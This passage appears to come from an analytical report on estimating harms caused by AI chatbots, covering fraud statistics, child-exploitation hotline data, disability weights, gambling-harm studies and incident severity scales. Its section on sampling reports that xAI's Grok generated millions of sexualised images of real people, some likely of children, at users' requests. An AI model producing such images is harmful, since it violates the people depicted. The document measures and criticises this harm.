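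For suicide, the amount of life lost also matters. Suppose a court finds that a chatbot contributed to the death of a man who was also depressed, drinking heavily and out of work. Without the chatbot, he might have died a month later, or he might have survived the crisis and lived another 40 years. The death is an etiologic case either way, but the loss is very different, and nobody can observe which would have happened. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, which is a good reason not to assume that he would have died soon anyway. An analyst could estimate the average loss by following similar people who survived a crisis, and then count years of life lost instead of weighting every death equally.

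## Complaints, crime statistics and sampled content

When a criminal uses a language model to harm someone else, the chat log may show, for example, a fraudster drafting an email but not what the victim lost. Surveys of chatbot users miss most victims, so an analyst has to start either from the victims, some of whom complain to the authorities, or from the harmful content itself.

### Correcting fraud losses for victims who never complain

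The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, counted $15.9 billion in reported fraud losses for the same year. These totals shouldn't be added together, because many losses may appear in both. The FTC's figures include reports from other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

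Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 that asked people whether they had been defrauded and whom they told. Only 4.8% of victims had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about companies, and fewer than 1% had complained to a state or federal agency.

As with unreported drug side effects, the correction is a single division:

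**true losses = reported losses / share of losses reported**

If victims report $1 billion and this is 5% of the true losses, the total is $20 billion. At 10% it would be $10 billion, and at 2% it would be $50 billion. Reporting rates vary by type of fraud. About 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to an agency or a bureau, but fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did.

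A second difficulty is that Anderson's 4.8% is a share of victims, while the formula needs a share of dollars. People who lose their savings are probably much more likely to complain than people who lose $50. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Victims | Loss per victim | Share who complain | True losses | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large frauds | 1,000 | $100,000 | 50% | $100 million | $50 million |
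| Small frauds | 99,000 | $500 | 4% | $49.5 million | $2 million |
| All | 100,000 | | 4.5% | $149.5 million | $52 million |

Dividing the reported $52 million by 4.5% gives about $1.2 billion, roughly eight times the true losses. An analyst should instead correct large and small losses separately.

This matters because losses above $100,000 make up about 68% of the dollars that older Americans report losing, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method. These estimates imply that victims reported between 3% and 24% of their losses. The FTC's highest estimate for consumers of all ages in 2024 is $195.9 billion.

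The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, gives a single figure instead of a range. Its report *The Scam Economy* (2026) put the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2024 at $119 billion or more, compared with $16.6 billion reported to the FBI. Its update, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), raises the estimate to $148.2 billion for 2025, about seven times the losses reported to the FBI. The group's figures for cryptocurrency crime and AI-related crime are also about seven times the reported losses, so it seems to have used one multiplier for everything. Given how much complaint rates vary in Anderson's surveys, the breakdown by type of crime is much less reliable than the total.

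### How much of the fraud is due to AI

The FBI's 2025 report was the first with a category for AI. That category contains 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total). Applying the Consumer Federation of America's multiplier to the $893 million gives $6.3 billion.

PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* loosely defines the FBI's AI category as complaints that "contained references to" AI. A victim who paid for shares in a fake AI company could be counted even if the scammer never used a chatbot. The category probably misses more cases than it wrongly includes, because victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI says its AI figures may be too low. The category also covers more than language models. The FBI's examples in KTVU's *FBI report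 adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) include cloned voices and forged identity documents.

Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Mengesha and colleagues put the number of AI-related investment complaints at about 4,400, which makes the average loss about $144,000. The average for other AI-related complaints is about $15,000, less than the $21,000 average for all complaints to the FBI. The high losses in the AI category may therefore be due more to investment scams than to AI.

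Even a perfect record of which scammers used AI would not show how much fraud AI caused. Scammers wrote persuasive emails long before chatbots existed, and many would still be doing so. Suppose that a gang uses a chatbot to write all its emails and steals $10 million a year. The share due to AI, the attributable fraction of the last section, depends on what the gang would have stolen without the chatbot:

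| What the chatbot changed | Losses without it | Losses with it | Share due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It saved the gang some typing | $10 million | $10 million | 0% |
| It made the emails more convincing | $8 million | $10 million | 20% |
| It let the gang reach five times as many people | $2 million | $10 million | 80% |

In all three cases, 100% of the fraud involved AI. The 80% may still be too high, because other scammers compete for the same victims. If half of the extra $8 million would have gone to another gang anyway, the share due to AI falls to 40%.

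The evidence doesn't settle which row is the most realistic. Mengesha and colleagues cite the telecoms company Verizon, which concludes in its annual report on data breaches that attackers mainly use AI to automate and scale up familiar techniques. Automation could fit the first row and scaling up the third. The paper also cites a financial industry group that thinks AI lowers the barriers to entry, in which case some of the criminals are new. The growth in fraud doesn't help much either, because it began well before ChatGPT's release. An FTC official told Congress that reported losses had risen in each of the past six years, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*.

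If victims reported between 5% and 25% of AI-related losses, and between 10% and 80% of those losses would not have happened without AI, the $893 million in reported losses corresponds to between about $360 million and $14 billion in losses caused by AI. This forty-fold range still excludes the losses of victims who complained without realising that the scammer had used AI.

### Cyberattacks, deepfake scams and cloned voices

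A trend might be easier to estimate than a total, since some errors cancel out if they stay the same from year to year. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find the trend for three kinds of crime but lacked a good denominator for each.

For cyberattacks, the researchers asked how many financial companies with at least 1,000 employees suffer data breaches in AI-enabled attacks. Verizon's reports cover November 2023 to October 2024 and the following twelve months. Between these periods, recorded breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in who sends data to Verizon, and company size is unknown for about 70% of the sector's breaches. Successful attacks made up 87% of the recorded incidents at large companies in the first period and 96% in the second. Companies seem to deal with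 failed attacks internally, so there is no count of all attacks from which to calculate a success rate. No source records which breaches involved AI, and the researchers rated the trend unclassifiable.

They reached the same conclusion about deepfake scams. The FBI's AI category begins in 2025, so there is no earlier year for comparison, and nobody knows how many people scammers approached with a deepfake. The number of victims is almost as uncertain. If the 4,400 AI-related investment complaints came from 4.8% of victims, there were about 92,000 victims. If they came from fewer than 1%, the share of victims in Anderson's survey who complained to a state or federal agency, there were more than 440,000. But both percentages come from surveys of mass-market fraud. Somebody who has lost $144,000 is surely more likely to contact the FBI than somebody who has bought useless diet pills, so the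 true number could easily be below 92,000.

Mengesha and colleagues could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud, in which a scammer imitates the voice of, say, a grandchild in trouble. But they had to measure exposure by the population scammers might target, rather than the people scammers did target. They call this population "a rather weak denominator". Suppose a country has 60 million older people in both of two years. From the first year to the second, cloned calls rise from 1 million to 3 million and victims from 1,000 to 2,000. The rate per older person doubles, while the rate per call falls by a third. Because the population barely changes, dividing by it adds almost nothing to the raw count of victims. The researchers say even a crude estimate of the number of people attacked would be more useful.

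### What a child-protection hotline's AI reports contain

Complaint data can mislead even when the counting is accurate. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US hotline for reports of child sexual exploitation. NCMEC gives these figures for reports connected with generative AI:

| Year | AI-related reports |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 |
| 2024 | 67,000 |
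| 2025 | 1.5 million |
| 2025 without Amazon AI Services | about 400,000 |

Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning material it had collected to train AI models, so the more than twentyfold increase in the first three rows doesn't mean that AI-made abuse images increased that much in a year. The scan compared the files' *hashes*, or digital fingerprints, with those of known abuse images. A match therefore meant that a photograph of a real victim, already known to the authorities, was in the data. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, quotes Amazon's statement that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon's reports made up nearly 80% of the hotline's 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

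Amazon's scanning accounts for about three quarters of the rise from 2024 to 2025. The exact share depends on how many of the 67,000 reports in 2024 were already Amazon's, since the company set up its reporting channel that year. The police also could not act on Amazon's reports. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon says it warned NCMEC from the start that it would not have enough information to make them actionable.

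Excluding Amazon's reports, the total still rose about sixfold, but the remaining reports are mixed too. NCMEC's *The work never stops* says that the AI label covers images that staff judged to be AI-generated and also other files, chats and activity in which AI played some part. More than 12,000 reports concerned abuse images that companies found in training data, more than 30,000 concerned attempts to generate such images, and just over 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed them. The last group, the closest to a count of AI-made abuse material, makes up about 0.5% of the 1.5 million reports.

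### Sampling the images that Grok made

Researchers can sometimes examine a random sample of the content instead of relying on complaints. They could do this in early 2026, when users of the social network X were asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs and Grok was posting the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December 2025. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results:

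| | Images in the sample | Share | Estimated total | 95% range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images, likely of children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

The last column follows from the size of the sample. Each sampled image represents about 231 others because the researchers chose it at random from a known number of images, so they can estimate a total from a sample of 20,000. A complaint to the FBI might represent 5 victims or 100, and there is no way to tell which from the complaint. For the same reason, even 1.5 million hotline reports can't be used to estimate a total.

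Classification error is a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error. CCDH used AI to help classify the images, so false alarms in rare categories are a problem here too. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in 200 of the other images as sexualised images of children, it would produce about 100 false alarms, about as many as CCDH counted in total. A person therefore has to check every flagged image.

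The definition matters even more. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that CCDH counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An image of a woman in a bikini would count even if she had asked Grok for it herself. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess consent. Yet an entry in the OECD's news-based monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), calls all three million images non-consensual. The monitor also has a second entry for the same images.

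Conger and colleagues, in the *New York Times*, separately estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH's estimate of three million also included men and children. Its figure for women alone was almost two million, according to *The Independent*, which is close to the *Times* estimate.

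The case for attributing the harm to the AI system is much stronger here than for fraud. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge. Even if all of these were sexualised images of women, Grok posted about 1.5 million more such images in the next nine days than in the previous nine. Some users may have switched from private "nudifier" apps, but the public alternatives were far smaller. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

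### A stricter definition and a lower rate

X restricted Grok's image tools in January. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied the images Grok still generated in public replies between 19 February and 27 March. They used ten accounts created for the study to visit Grok's replies at random times, and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could retrieve the images from 50,041 of those conversations.

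The researchers counted a conversation only if a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 (58%), or 3.05% of the conversations with images. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person shown, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. The gap between the two percentages reflects doubt about consent, not a margin of error.

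The true margin is wider. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and if the researchers had missed those cases, the rate would have been about 2.4%. The rate could also be higher than estimated, because X or the users may have deleted the worst images. If all 1,436 conversations with missing images were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.

The figures of 65% of Grok's images in January and 3% in March can't show how much abuse fell, because they measure different things. The January figure includes swimwear regardless of who asked for it, while the March figure counts only images made in response to an explicit request about a real person. X's restrictions and the end of the craze probably both reduced the abuse.

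One person can appear in many images, so the number of victims may also be much smaller than the number of images. The 43,000 videos on Mr. Deepfakes showed 3,800 people, or about 11 videos per person. If Grok's three million images all showed real people, they could represent three million victims at one image each, or about 270,000 at 11 each. Fontana and colleagues found that 86% of the abusive conversations targeted a single person, but they did not count the number of different people in the whole sample. They report that private individuals made up nearly a quarter of the targets, but this is weak evidence because the model that categorized targets was right only 52% of the time.

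The confirmed cases also vary in severity. About 42% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, while others involved a costume or a change of pose. An analyst would have to weight these differently, and the harm to a victim may depend more on who sees the image than on what it shows.

### Where sampling is possible

Random sampling requires access to the content. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research on the problem by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group. X's owner, Elon Musk, sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from the site. A judge dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The samples also cover only what Grok posted publicly. Only xAI could draw a random sample of the sexual images people made in private on Grok's own app and website. Conger and colleagues found that the January restrictions did not apply there and that people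 could still make such images.

For fraud, the equivalent of a random sample of images is a random sample of people. Anderson used surveys of this kind, which reached victims who had never complained to anyone, but the most recent was in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. A new survey could estimate total losses without correcting for under-reporting. Victims could not reliably say whether the scammer had used AI, but researchers could estimate how often scammers did from the messages they sent. Mengesha and colleagues report that the proportion of malicious emails written by AI had doubled by the second half of 2024. Combining samples of people and messages would give a reasonable estimate of the losses in which AI played a part, though not of what the same scammers would have stolen without it.

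## Putting mild and severe harms on one scale

Severity, the fourth factor of the accounting formula, needs a common unit. The usual unit for harms to health is the *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost.

### How DALYs work

A DALY total has two parts:

**DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability**

The years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the life expectancy remaining at the age of death. The second part covers people who are ill or injured but alive:

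**years lived with disability = cases × disability weight × duration in years**

The *disability weight* is a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Two years in a state with a weight of 0.25 count as half a DALY.

The most widely used weights come from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), an international project that measures the health lost to hundreds of diseases and injuries. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) introduced its current method, in which members of the public read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different health problems and say which person is healthier. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) pooled answers from about 61,000 people, collected through surveys in nine countries and an open web survey.

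The researchers infer how far apart two health states are from how much respondents disagree about which person is healthier, so no respondent has to give a disease a number. If respondents split evenly, the statistical model treats the two states as about equally bad. If 69% call the first person healthier, it places the states half a unit apart, and if 84% do, a full unit apart. With enough overlapping pairs, the model can place every state on one line.

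That line doesn't mark zero or death, so to convert positions into weights, the researchers need a second type of question, in which people compare two health programmes. Suppose one programme saves 1,000 people from a quick death and another spares 5,000 people a lifelong illness. A respondent who thinks the two programmes do equal good implies a weight of 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2 for the illness.

| Health state | Weight | 95% interval |
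|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder, mild | 0.030 | 0.018 to 0.046 |
| Anxiety disorder, moderate | 0.133 | 0.091 to 0.186 |
| Anxiety disorder, severe | 0.523 | 0.362 to 0.677 |
| Depressive episode, mild | 0.145 | 0.099 to 0.209 |
| Depressive episode, moderate | 0.396 | 0.267 to 0.531 |
| Depressive episode, severe | 0.658 | 0.477 to 0.807 |

These are probably still the current weights. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) lists surveys in the same nine countries.

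### One million mild cases

If chatbots give one million people mild anxiety for a tenth of a year (about five weeks), the loss is 1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 3,000 DALYs. A person who dies at 20 with 68 years of life remaining loses 68 DALYs, so the anxiety is equivalent to about 44 such deaths (3,000 / 68).

| Assumption | DALYs | Equivalent deaths at age 20 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3,000 | 44 |
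| Weight halved to 0.015 | 1,500 | 22 |
| Duration halved | 1,500 | 22 |
| Weight and duration both halved | 750 | 11 |
| A tenth of the cases would have occurred anyway | 2,700 | 40 |
| Nine tenths would have occurred anyway | 300 | 4 |
| Weight at either end of its 95% interval | 1,800 to 4,600 | 26 to 68 |

The factors multiply, so a given percentage error in any of them changes the result by the same percentage. The least certain factor is the attributable fraction, the share of harm that would not have occurred without the model. An error of a few hundredths in a survey's weights matters much less than not knowing whether that fraction is 90%, 10% or zero.

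The weight also has to match the condition being counted. GBD's weights for anxiety are for people with a disorder. *Grading disorder severity and averted burden by access to treatment* reports that GBD bases its split between mild, moderate and severe cases on a 1997 Australian survey, using respondents who met the diagnostic criteria within the past 30 days. A user who worries for a month because a chatbot wrongly suggested cancer may not meet those criteria. The closest state in GBD's list may be anxiety about a diagnosis, which has a weight of 0.012. Using that weight would reduce the estimate from 3,000 DALYs to 1,200.

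Errors in the other direction are just as easy to make. If 2% of the million people had severe anxiety instead of mild, the total would rise by a third, to almost 4,000 DALYs. Most real populations include both mild and severe cases. The GBD collaborators estimate that 470 million people had anxiety disorders in 2023 and that these caused 55.4 million DALYs, or 0.12 per person, four times the weight for a mild case. The figure for major depression is about 0.20 per person.

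GBD counts suicides under self-harm, not mental disorders. Its total for mental disorders, 171 million DALYs, includes only 13,300 years of life lost, all from anorexia. Multiplying the extra cases of depression caused by chatbots by GBD's loss per case would therefore leave out every suicide, so an analyst would need a separate row for suicides.

Second, when one person has two illnesses, GBD combines their weights by multiplying the health that remains after each. For severe depression and severe anxiety, this gives 1 − (1 − 0.658) × (1 − 0.523) = 0.84. Adding the weights would give 1.18, which is worse than death. If a chatbot causes severe anxiety in someone who is already severely depressed, the added loss is therefore 0.18 rather than 0.52. Many of the people most at risk from chatbots are already ill, so adding the weights would overstate the harm to them. But under this method the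 same injury counts for less when it happens to a sick person, which some people will find objectionable.

### How solid the weights are

Respondents who saw the same pair of descriptions twice gave the same answer 71% of the time. Individual answers are therefore only moderately consistent, but averages over tens of thousands of people are stable. Salomon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.992 between their weights and those from the previous round for the health states included in both.

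The wording of the descriptions is a bigger problem. The first description of complete hearing loss did not mention difficulty in relating to other people, and the weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215 when the researchers added it. Nobody has written or tested a description of dependence on a chatbot, and including a sentence about neglected friends could raise its weight in a similar way.

Small disability weights matter most for mild, widespread harms, and they are the least certain relative to their size. A separate Dutch survey, *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, gives severe neck pain a weight of 0.279, close to GBD's 0.229. It gives a mild infection 0.013, more than double GBD's 0.006. Using the Dutch weight instead of GBD's would therefore more than double a total made up of mild infections.

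With a billion users, even a difference in the third decimal place of a disability weight has a large effect on the total. Between the two rounds of GBD, four fifths of the weights changed by at least 0.002. An error of that size, applied to a billion people for a year, is 2 million DALYs, equivalent to about 29,000 deaths at age 20. Analysts should assign a small weight to all users of a product only if there is direct evidence that they are worse off.

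The scale's link between illness and death is also weaker than the survey's size suggests. It comes only from the questions about health programmes, and Salomon and colleagues discarded the European answers to these because a separate analysis suggested they were not valid. The whole scale therefore depends on answers from the earlier web survey, in which 93% of participants had higher education.

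Finally, the formula treats ten people who are anxious for a month as equal to one person who is anxious for ten months. In the surveys, people ranked the states in almost the same way whether they imagined them lasting a week or a lifetime, which is somewhat reassuring. But both states in a pair always lasted equally long, so we can't conclude from the answers that the loss is proportional to time.

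### What happened when researchers did this for gambling

Gambling is the closest precedent because it is a legal product and most customers use it without serious trouble, but some use it compulsively and a few die after using it. *Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria* (Browne, Langham et al., 2016) estimated how much healthy life people in that Australian state lose to gambling.

GBD had no suitable weights, so the researchers made their own, using two methods that Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2022) describe. On a *visual analogue scale*, people mark on a line how good or bad a condition is. In a *time trade-off*, they say how much of their life they would give up to avoid the condition. Someone who would accept 8.7 years in full health instead of 10 years with a gambling problem implicitly gives the problem a weight of 0.13.

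| Gamblers | Weight | Share of total burden | Implied number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 0.13 | 50% | 393,000 |
| Moderate-risk | 0.29 | 35% | 121,000 |
| Problem | 0.44 | 15% | 35,000 |

The total was 101,675 years of healthy life lost, about two thirds of the figure for alcohol problems or for major depression. The last column divides each group's share of this total by its weight. A problem gambler loses more than three times as much healthy life as a low-risk gambler, but there are 11 low-risk gamblers for each problem gambler, so low- and moderate-risk gamblers account for 85% of the burden.

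Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King objected that much of this was not harm. Many of the items that low-risk gamblers ticked most often on the harm checklist seem to describe time or money they could have spent on something else (Delfabbro, King and Georgiou, 2022). Economists call this an opportunity cost, and every hobby has one. Someone who spends $50 at the races has less to spend on restaurants, but so does someone who spends it on a concert.

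Browne's side replied that the critics were treating harm as something a gambler either has or lacks, and were confusing it with a gambling disorder. They argued that harm comes in degrees, and that people can lose some quality of life without having a disorder, just as a moderate drinker can have hangovers.

The reply is right about degrees, but it doesn't show that 0.13 is the right weight for low-risk gamblers. In GBD's list, 0.133 is the weight for a moderate anxiety disorder, and 0.288, almost exactly the weight for moderate-risk gamblers, is the weight for people undergoing their first treatment for cancer. It is hard to believe that the average low-risk gambler is as badly off as someone with a moderate anxiety disorder. The two studies used different questions, so their weights may not be comparable, which is a problem for anyone who wants to compare gambling with depression. The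 gambling weights may also be inflated, because many people who gamble heavily also drink heavily or are depressed, and they may blame gambling for all their problems.

However, milder cases would still make up most of the harm if their weights were cut to about a quarter. If low-risk gamblers had a weight of 0.03, the same as mild anxiety, their share of the burden would fall from 50% to 19%. If the weight for moderate-risk gamblers were cut in the same proportion, the two groups together would still account for 56% of the burden, although the total would fall by almost two thirds.

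Far more people use chatbots than gamble in Victoria, so the same arithmetic could easily assign most of the harm from chatbots to people with mild problems. It could also give that result if those people had not been harmed at all. Many users would say yes if a questionnaire asked whether they had spent more time with a chatbot than they intended, or had less time for other things, and a weight of 0.01 for each of 50 million people would yield 500,000 DALYs a year. A better questionnaire would ask about losses that users regret and that affect their sleep, work or relationships. It would also put the same questions to people who spend their evenings on television or video games.

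The gambling precedent is weaker on causation. Chatbot users' own attributions of harm deserve less trust than gamblers', because a user who has become lonelier often cannot tell whether the chatbot contributed, while a gambler who cannot pay the rent usually knows that gambling took the money.

### Harms that DALYs leave out

GBD was designed to measure loss of health rather than loss of welfare. A student who can no longer write without help, a job applicant rejected by a biased model, a person whose private messages leaked, and someone who believes a false story about an election are all still healthy, so a DALY total includes them only if they become ill as a result. For a woman whose face appears in an abusive image, it might count a few months of anxiety but not the violation itself.

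A *wellbeing-year* is a broader unit, equal to a change of one point for one person for one year on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction. If losing money to a scammer lowers a victim's satisfaction from 7 to 5 for a year, the loss is 2 wellbeing-years, whether or not a doctor would diagnose anything. Researchers can measure life satisfaction directly with surveys, which is an advantage when estimating the harm from dependence, discrimination and fraud.

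But wellbeing-years also miss some harms. A person who never learns of a privacy breach reports no loss. A user whom a chatbot has convinced that they are a genius may report a gain, at least until the belief leads to trouble. The loss counted for a death also depends on which satisfaction score is treated as equivalent to being dead, and that choice is debatable. A 20-year-old with a satisfaction of 7 and 68 years to live loses 476 wellbeing-years if that score is 0, but 340 if it is 2. Suppose mild anxiety lowers satisfaction by half a point for a tenth of a year. One million cases would then equal 105 such deaths with the score at 0 and 147 with it at 2, compared with 44 in DALYs.

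Money could also serve as the common scale, since fraud losses already come in dollars and governments often put a price on health. The $893 million in AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI would equal about 8,900 DALYs at $100,000 per DALY, or about 17,900 at $50,000. But a $15,000 loss can ruin a pensioner and make no difference to a bank. Prices based on what people would pay to avoid a harm also make harm to the poor look smaller, because they can't afford to pay as much. And because stolen money still exists, an economist might count only the victim's distress and the resources wasted on the crime, while most people would count the whole theft.

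### Severity scales for AI incidents

Incident databases avoid these conversions by sorting events into ordered levels. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, applied such a scale to 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *CSETv0* page, the levels run from "negligible", an easily fixed inconvenience, to "critical", in which many people die or nearly die. Of the 100 incidents, 46 were negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and the severity of 16 was unclear.

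These levels mix harm with near misses, so an incident in which a car almost kills a pedestrian can get the same rating as one in which it does. They also seem hard to apply. Eight of the incidents involved deaths and should have been rated severe or critical, but at most seven can have been. CSET's later framework, *Adding structure to AI Harm*, left severity and the spread of harm to future versions.

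MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate every incident in the database on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in each of 13 categories. It began as a proof of concept, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The categories now include psychological harm and *epistemic harm* (harm to what people know and believe), so the tracker covers some of what DALYs miss. MIT says the model agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT also warns that the scale rates single incidents and does not capture diffuse harms that build up over many events. One million cases of mild anxiety would therefore be missing or appear as a single entry with one rating.

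Levels like these are *ordinal*, meaning that they give an order but no distances. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but nothing makes it twice as bad. Adding the levels assumes distances that nobody has measured, and the choice of distances can reverse a comparison:

| | Incidents | Sum if the levels count as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Sum if they count as 1, 2, 5, 50, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | Three at level 3 | 9 | 15 |
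| Chatbot B | Two at level 1, one at level 5 | 7 | 1,002 |

Both sets of numbers keep the levels in order, but chatbot A did more harm under the first set and chatbot B did more under the second. If level 1 is an annoyance and level 5 is a death, the second set is surely closer to the truth. Averages have the same problem because they also depend on the numbers assigned to the levels.

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, propose an index that is supposed to need only the order. For each category of harm, they plot the levels against the cumulative share of cases and measure the area under the curve. With M levels, that area works out as

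**index = (average level − 0.5) / M**

The index is therefore the average level on a different scale, and it still assumes equal steps between levels. Ten incidents at level 3 of 5 have the same index, 0.5, as five at level 1 and five at level 5, even if the first set is ten sprained wrists and the second is five annoyances and five deaths.

The choice of levels is a bigger problem. Vei and colleagues used 816 annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, the third catalogue of AI incidents. The annotations did not record how severe each harm was, so the researchers instead ranked nine groups of affected people, with artists at the bottom and the general public at the top. They call the ranking illustrative, but under it a fatal injury to an artist would count for less than a nuisance to the public. Political and economic harms came out worst, with an index of 0.85. This result mostly reflects which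 groups the researchers ranked highest. Swapping a few neighbouring groups barely changed the order of the categories, but across all possible rankings the index for political and economic harms runs from 0.13 to 0.86.

A follow-up paper, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), uses MIT's severity ratings of 1,498 incidents to measure how unevenly the incidents are spread over the severity levels. Environmental harm had the highest value, 0.461, and the researchers suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination. But the formula gives 0.462 whenever all incidents have the same rating, and nearly every incident had the lowest positive rating for environmental harm. The category ranks first because the database contains almost no serious cases of it. Giudici and colleagues do caution that a higher value does not by itself mean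 greater severity, more cases or more importance to society.

None of these indices changes if the number of incidents at every level grows a hundredfold, so they could not produce a total even if the levels were perfect. An analyst can still use ordinal ratings to count the incidents at each level, or above a given level, and to decide which ones to investigate first.

### Can many small harms outweigh a death?

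The differences between DALY values are meaningful, so the arithmetic is legitimate. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether it is morally right to treat a million cases of mild anxiety as equivalent to 44 deaths.

The best-known argument against adding harms across people comes from T. M. Scanlon. In his example, a technician is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. The only way to stop them at once is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue the technician however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint comparable to the technician's. By the same reasoning, a person with five weeks of mild anxiety has no complaint comparable to that of someone who died, and this is still true when a million people have such anxiety, because none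 of them suffers the total.

People who favour adding mild and severe harms together, such as Alastair Norcross, point out that we regularly accept deaths for the sake of small conveniences. A much lower speed limit would save many lives, but most people oppose it because it would make journeys longer. Their opposition would be indefensible if no number of small losses could outweigh a death.

Supporters of a single scale also argue by small steps. One death seems less bad than a thousand people losing both legs. One person losing both legs seems less bad than a thousand people losing a hand, and so on down to mild anxiety. Anyone who accepts every step, and accepts that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, must conclude that enough mild anxiety is worse than a death. A common compromise is to let lesser harms add up against a greater one only if they are close enough to it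 in severity, so that many lost hands could outweigh a death but no amount of mild anxiety could. The cutoff is hard to set, because a tiny difference in severity would then decide whether millions of cases could outweigh a death or would count for nothing against it.

The trade seems less strange when considered as a risk to each person. Forty-four deaths among a million people is a risk of about 1 in 23,000 each. Some 20-year-olds might accept that risk to avoid five weeks of mild anxiety, since people accept risks of death for fairly modest benefits. If everyone in the group would accept it, it is hard to say that the deaths are worse for them than the anxiety.

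This argument works only if everyone faces about the same risk, which is doubtful for chatbots. The deaths that families have blamed on them mostly involve people who were already suicidal or delusional, while the mild harms could fall on almost anyone. Even if each person would accept a small risk of death to avoid a small risk of anxiety for themselves, that would not justify leaving some people with a large risk of death so that others have less anxiety.

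The survey answers behind the weights also don't establish that enough mild harms can equal a death. Most of them concern which of two people is healthier, and someone can consistently rank an anxious person slightly below a healthy one while denying that any number of anxious people adds up to a death. Only the questions about health programmes ask respondents to weigh many mild cases against deaths.

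### Reporting a profile

An analyst can avoid taking sides by reporting a *profile*, which lists the harms at each level of severity separately. Here is one for an imaginary chatbot over one year, counting only harm that the chatbot caused:

| Harm | People | Loss per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death at age 20 | 20 | 68 years | 1,360 DALYs |
| Severe depression for half a year | 1,000 | 0.658 × 0.5 years | 329 DALYs |
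| Mild anxiety for a tenth of a year | 1,000,000 | 0.03 × 0.1 years | 3,000 DALYs |
| Fraud | 5,000 | $6,000 | $30 million |
| Abusive images | 10,000 | No agreed unit | 10,000 people |

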